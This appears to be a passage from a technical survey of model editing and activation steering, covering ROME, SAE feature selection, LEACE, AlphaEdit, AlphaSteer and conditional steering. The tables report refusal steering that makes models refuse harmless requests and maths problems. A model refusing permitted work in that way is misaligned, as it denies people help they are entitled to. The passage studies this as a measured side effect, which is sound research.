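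Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

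Edits to activations can also work as well in random locations as in chosen ones. Earlier work had made Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding vectors to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen using probes. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) confirmed that these vectors worked much better in the chosen heads than in random ones. But when they trained the edits to work as well as possible, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model. Five of the 24 single heads they tried were as effective on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

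If many sites can produce the target effect, the developer can pick the one with the fewest side effects, but has to measure side effects at each site. Localisation can still narrow the search. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change facts, including facts about athletes. When they selected the parts by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, the edits were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Editing the MLP layers that look up the fact had fewer side effects, and the changes held up better when the team reworded the questions or tried to retrain the model on the old facts. For the athletes, they found these layers by noting where a probe's ability to read the athlete's sport rose quickly. They argue that tracing tends to select components that turn a fact into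 an answer, which many facts share, and that changing these components leaves the fact itself in place.

The best place to intervene also depends on the method. *TADA!* (2026), a study of audio-generation models, found that restricting steering to layers located by patching improved activation steering but made a weight-based method much worse. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), Gemma-2-9B averaged 79.1% accuracy on reasoning and maths questions when the steered activations were chosen at random, and 84.0% when they were chosen by the paper's own criterion. A simpler criterion gave 83.1%, so most of the gain over random selection did not depend on using the best criterion.

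### Choosing features by what they do to the output

Researchers usually choose an SAE feature for steering by reading the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often selects features that detect a concept in the input but do little to make the model write about it. To find features that do affect the output, they first list the 20 tokens whose logits the feature's direction would raise most if it acted on the logits directly. They then steer strongly with the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and compute

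P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The test takes about one run per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features with high output scores are mostly in the last third of the layers.

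A weak effect on the output can lead to side effects because the developer has to push harder. The team tested its filter on AxBench, a steering benchmark that combines scores for expressing the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The results are for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as first published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
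| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly the improvement over the published results. Compared with their own rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered average also excludes the concepts whose features failed the test, and a developer may need one of those concepts. Prompting still scored about twice as high.

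A feature that strongly affects one behavior can also affect others. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) chose a feature in Phi-3 Mini because fixing it at a high value reliably made the model refuse harmful requests. The table shows what else changed.

| Feature's value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K (maths) |
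|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fixed | 58% | 6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 91% | 41% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96% | 68% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The model never refused a question from the benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the lower scores on general knowledge and maths. Raising the value from 10 to 12 increased the model's refusal rate by 5 percentage points and lowered its MMLU score by 23 points.

Steering with several features at once needs a different selection method, because the features with the best individual scores don't always make the best set. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, took the 100 features that best separated two kinds of text and replaced the lower half with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these partly random sets steered better than the original, probably because SAEs split a concept into several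 similar features, some of which rank low. Adding the close neighbours of top-ranked features usually raised the success rate by one or two points, and by 4.5 points in the best case, with almost no change in fluency.

Khan and colleagues found that features with close neighbours also tend to need less steering strength in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen3-8B, the closeness of a feature's neighbours predicted only whether steering with it would work at all. A developer could use this measure to discard poor candidates before running the model, but would still have to test the rest.

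### Projecting out a protected direction

If the developer knows which feature an edit must not change, they can remove the part of the edit that points along it. For an edit v and a protected direction p of length 1, the new edit is

v′ = v − (v · p)p

In the example with three features at 120 degrees, v is the poisons direction (1, 0) and p is the chess direction (−0.5, 0.87). Their dot product is −0.5, so v′ = (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.75, 0.43). The readings change as follows:

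| Edit | Poisons | Chess | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original push | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chess protected | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Chess protected, push strengthened to restore the target effect | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The projection protects chess completely, but it weakens the target effect and moves the spill to opera. For the same target effect, the spill onto opera is twice what it was before the projection. If the developer also protects opera, nothing of the edit remains, because the chess and opera directions together span both dimensions of the space.

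In models with more dimensions, developers can protect more directions while keeping the same share of the target effect. Protecting k independent random directions in d dimensions preserves an average of 1 − k/d of the effect. With 1,000 protected directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 76% remains. But if the model represents 65,536 features, the developer can protect only a small minority of them, and the edit still affects the others. Projection therefore works best when a few side effects matter far more than the rest.

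The projection also has to use the direction along which later components read the protected feature. Using a different direction may be one reason steering vectors still changed the share of unsafe responses after researchers removed the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction.

### Erasing a concept with the least change

Sometimes the developer wants to remove a concept altogether and has no list of features to protect. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE gives texts with the concept the same average activation as texts without it.

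Suppose the first number in an activation is affected both by whether a text is about poisons and by whether it is a question, while the second number depends only on whether it is a question:

| Text | Activation | First number set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons, question | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Poisons, statement | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Other, question | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
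| Other, statement | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The averages for poisons and other texts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first number. Setting that number to zero removes the difference, but also the information about questions that the number contains. LEACE uses the second number to estimate how much of the first comes from the question, and subtracts only the rest. Both edits make the two groups identical, but the average squared change is 2 for zeroing and 1 for LEACE.

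In general, if c is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (which must be invertible here), LEACE computes

h′ = h − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the kind of text used to estimate these averages. A later layer may still recover the concept nonlinearly or recompute it from other token positions. The edit that moves the activations the shortest distance also isn't always the least harmful, because a small change along an important direction can do more damage than a large change that doesn't affect later layers.

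### Making an edit ignore certain inputs

Null-space methods use projection to restrict which inputs an edit responds to, rather than what it writes. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) applies this to weight edits like ROME's. The edited matrix W takes a key, a vector that encodes a subject and a relation, and returns a vector that encodes the answer. Adding Δ to W changes the output for a key k by Δk, so the edit doesn't affect a fact if Δk = 0 for its key.

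Suppose the keys of two protected facts are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0). An edit whose strength is 0.5 times the third number wouldn't affect either fact. It would have its full strength of 1 for a new fact with the key (1, 1, 2). But a related fact outside the protected sample, with the key (1, 2, 1.8), would receive 90% of the change.

In a real model, Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero are orthogonal to every protected key. If these eigenvectors are the columns of U, then P = UUᵀ projects onto the directions they span, and the edit ΔP has no effect on any protected key. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the team treats those below 0.01 as zero. A higher cut-off would make more directions available for edits but protect the old facts less well.

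After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time. On questions about similar subjects, it preferred the right answer 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before editing. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that lacks the projection, scored 65.7% and 51.6% on the same two measures. The projection helped, but the model still became less accurate on neighbouring facts, probably because their keys resemble those of the edited facts.

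Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then continued editing. After 5,000 edits, the success rate was about 49% in all four models, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. They suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits and used-up directions don't become free again. In Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and the model also became worse at identifying which requests to refuse.

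AlphaEdit hardly worked on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that it failed on Gemma-2 because the model rescales each MLP block's output, which AlphaEdit's derivation doesn't account for. Even the original models often generated incoherent text after editing, although their scores for facts looked good. They couldn't determine whether the edits or a fault in the code caused this.

The same mathematics works for activations. In *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the model runs with

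h′ = h + λΔPh

where P now projects onto directions that harmless prompts hardly use. The team fits Δ so that ΔPh is close to the refusal vector r on harmful prompts. A harmless prompt then gets almost no push, and a harmful one gets nearly the whole of λr. If harmless prompts used every direction, P would be zero and the method could do nothing, so it depends on harmful prompts having some component that harmless ones lack.

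### Steering only when a trigger fires

Conditional steering compares the activation with a stored pattern for the inputs that need steering, and adds a vector only if the similarity reaches a threshold. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST, a conditional method, using seven kinds of attack designed to get past a model's safeguards. Their utility score averages four tests: answering harmless requests, following instructions and two sets of maths problems.

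| Method | Llama 8B: attacks refused | Utility | Qwen 7B: attacks refused | Utility | Gemma 9B: attacks refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48% | 67.1 | 21% | 77.6 | 25% | 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100% | 29.1 | 100% | 19.7 | 99% | 2.4 |
| CAST | 81% | 30.2 | 67% | 30.1 | 73% | 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 92% | 67.3 | 97% | 75.9 | 98% | 62.4 |

CAST scored 0% on both sets of maths problems in all three models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which classified the maths problems as harmful, so the models refused them. On the test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, CAST lowered Llama's score by only 2.4 points, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the failure on maths. The trigger also seems to miss some attacks, since Qwen refused 25% of requests under one attack with or without CAST.

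Even a very accurate trigger can fire mostly on harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the trigger fires on 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it fires on 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so 91% of the steered requests are harmless. This may be acceptable if the errors are spread evenly across subjects, but not if they all fall on one subject, as they did with maths.

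Siu and colleagues got better results from conditional steering in *SteeringSafety*. It reduced refusal as effectively as steering every input without their usual filter on strength, and had fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions they had used to set the threshold for steering.

Conditional steering still had severe side effects in one case. Steering Llama-3.1-8B not to contradict a supplied text made it comply with more harmful requests, agree far more often with toxic statements and do worse on moral judgement. The model is unchanged when the trigger doesn't fire, so the trigger must have fired on many of the prompts in those other tests. A developer can easily check for this before steering by counting how often the trigger fires on each test set.

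A trigger also doesn't reduce side effects on the inputs where steering is applied. That matters little if the result is a short refusal, but a model steered against hallucination still has to write a useful answer. Instead of using a fixed threshold, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies the steering strength for each token, and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer in three models. The strength is set by a single number per token, so a developer can see which words caused the steering.

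### Steering during training

Fine-tuning a model to state facts it didn't know before may also make it more likely to hallucinate, which means stating things it has no basis for. Preventative steering counters this by adding the vector for the unwanted trait, in this case hallucination, to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already shifts the model towards hallucination, fine-tuning is less likely to change the weights in that direction. The developer removes the vector before anyone uses the model.

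*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from a research programme at Anthropic, compared preventative steering with ordinary steering away from hallucination after training. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 facts from after the model's training data ended. They wrote 20 training conversations about each fact and tested the model with a new wording. For each method, they chose the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level.

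| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | Hallucination | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | Original level | Original level |
| Fine-tuning alone | 93% | Higher | – |
| Steering during use | 37% | Original level | Substantially lower |
| Steering during training | 79% | Original level | Largely preserved |

Both methods reduced hallucination to the same level, so their side effects can be compared fairly. Steering during training lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, and steering during use lowered it by 56. One explanation is that steering the model away from stating things it is uncertain about also suppresses facts it has only just learned.

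The researchers also applied the method to medical data that doesn't cause bad behaviour. The MMLU score hardly changed, while the scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, so a developer would need to test for that before treating the lower hallucination score as a benefit. The experiments covered one small model, and MMLU was the only test of general ability. The method is useful only to someone who is training the model anyway, and removing the vector afterwards doesn't undo whatever the weights have learned.

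### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on why the edit spreads. For example, if a component does the same job for two tasks, a trigger can help when the tasks' inputs differ. The table includes two remedies from earlier sections: training a subspace to protect other attributes, and editing only neurons that distinguish a word's meanings.

| Cause of the spill | Remedy | Main cost or limit |
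|---|---|---|
| The edited component also serves other tasks | Try other sites that give the same target effect | Side effects have to be measured at each site |
| The feature detects the concept but barely affects the output, so it needs a large push | Select features by their effect on the output | A strong effect can still be unspecific |
| The edit overlaps with a few known directions | Project those directions out | The target effect weakens and spill moves to unprotected features |
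| Erasing a concept also removes unrelated information | LEACE | Nonlinear traces of the concept can remain |
| The edit responds to inputs it should leave alone | Null-space projection | It needs directions that those inputs don't use |
| Every input gets the same push, whether or not it needs one | Conditional steering | The trigger makes mistakes, and spill remains wherever it fires |
| Several attributes share the edited subspace | Train the subspace to protect the other attributes | The target effect may nearly disappear |
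| A neuron responds to several meanings of a word | Edit only sense-selective neurons | The measured gains are small |
| Fine-tuning teaches an unwanted trait along with the new material | Steer towards the trait during training | The model learns somewhat less of the new material |
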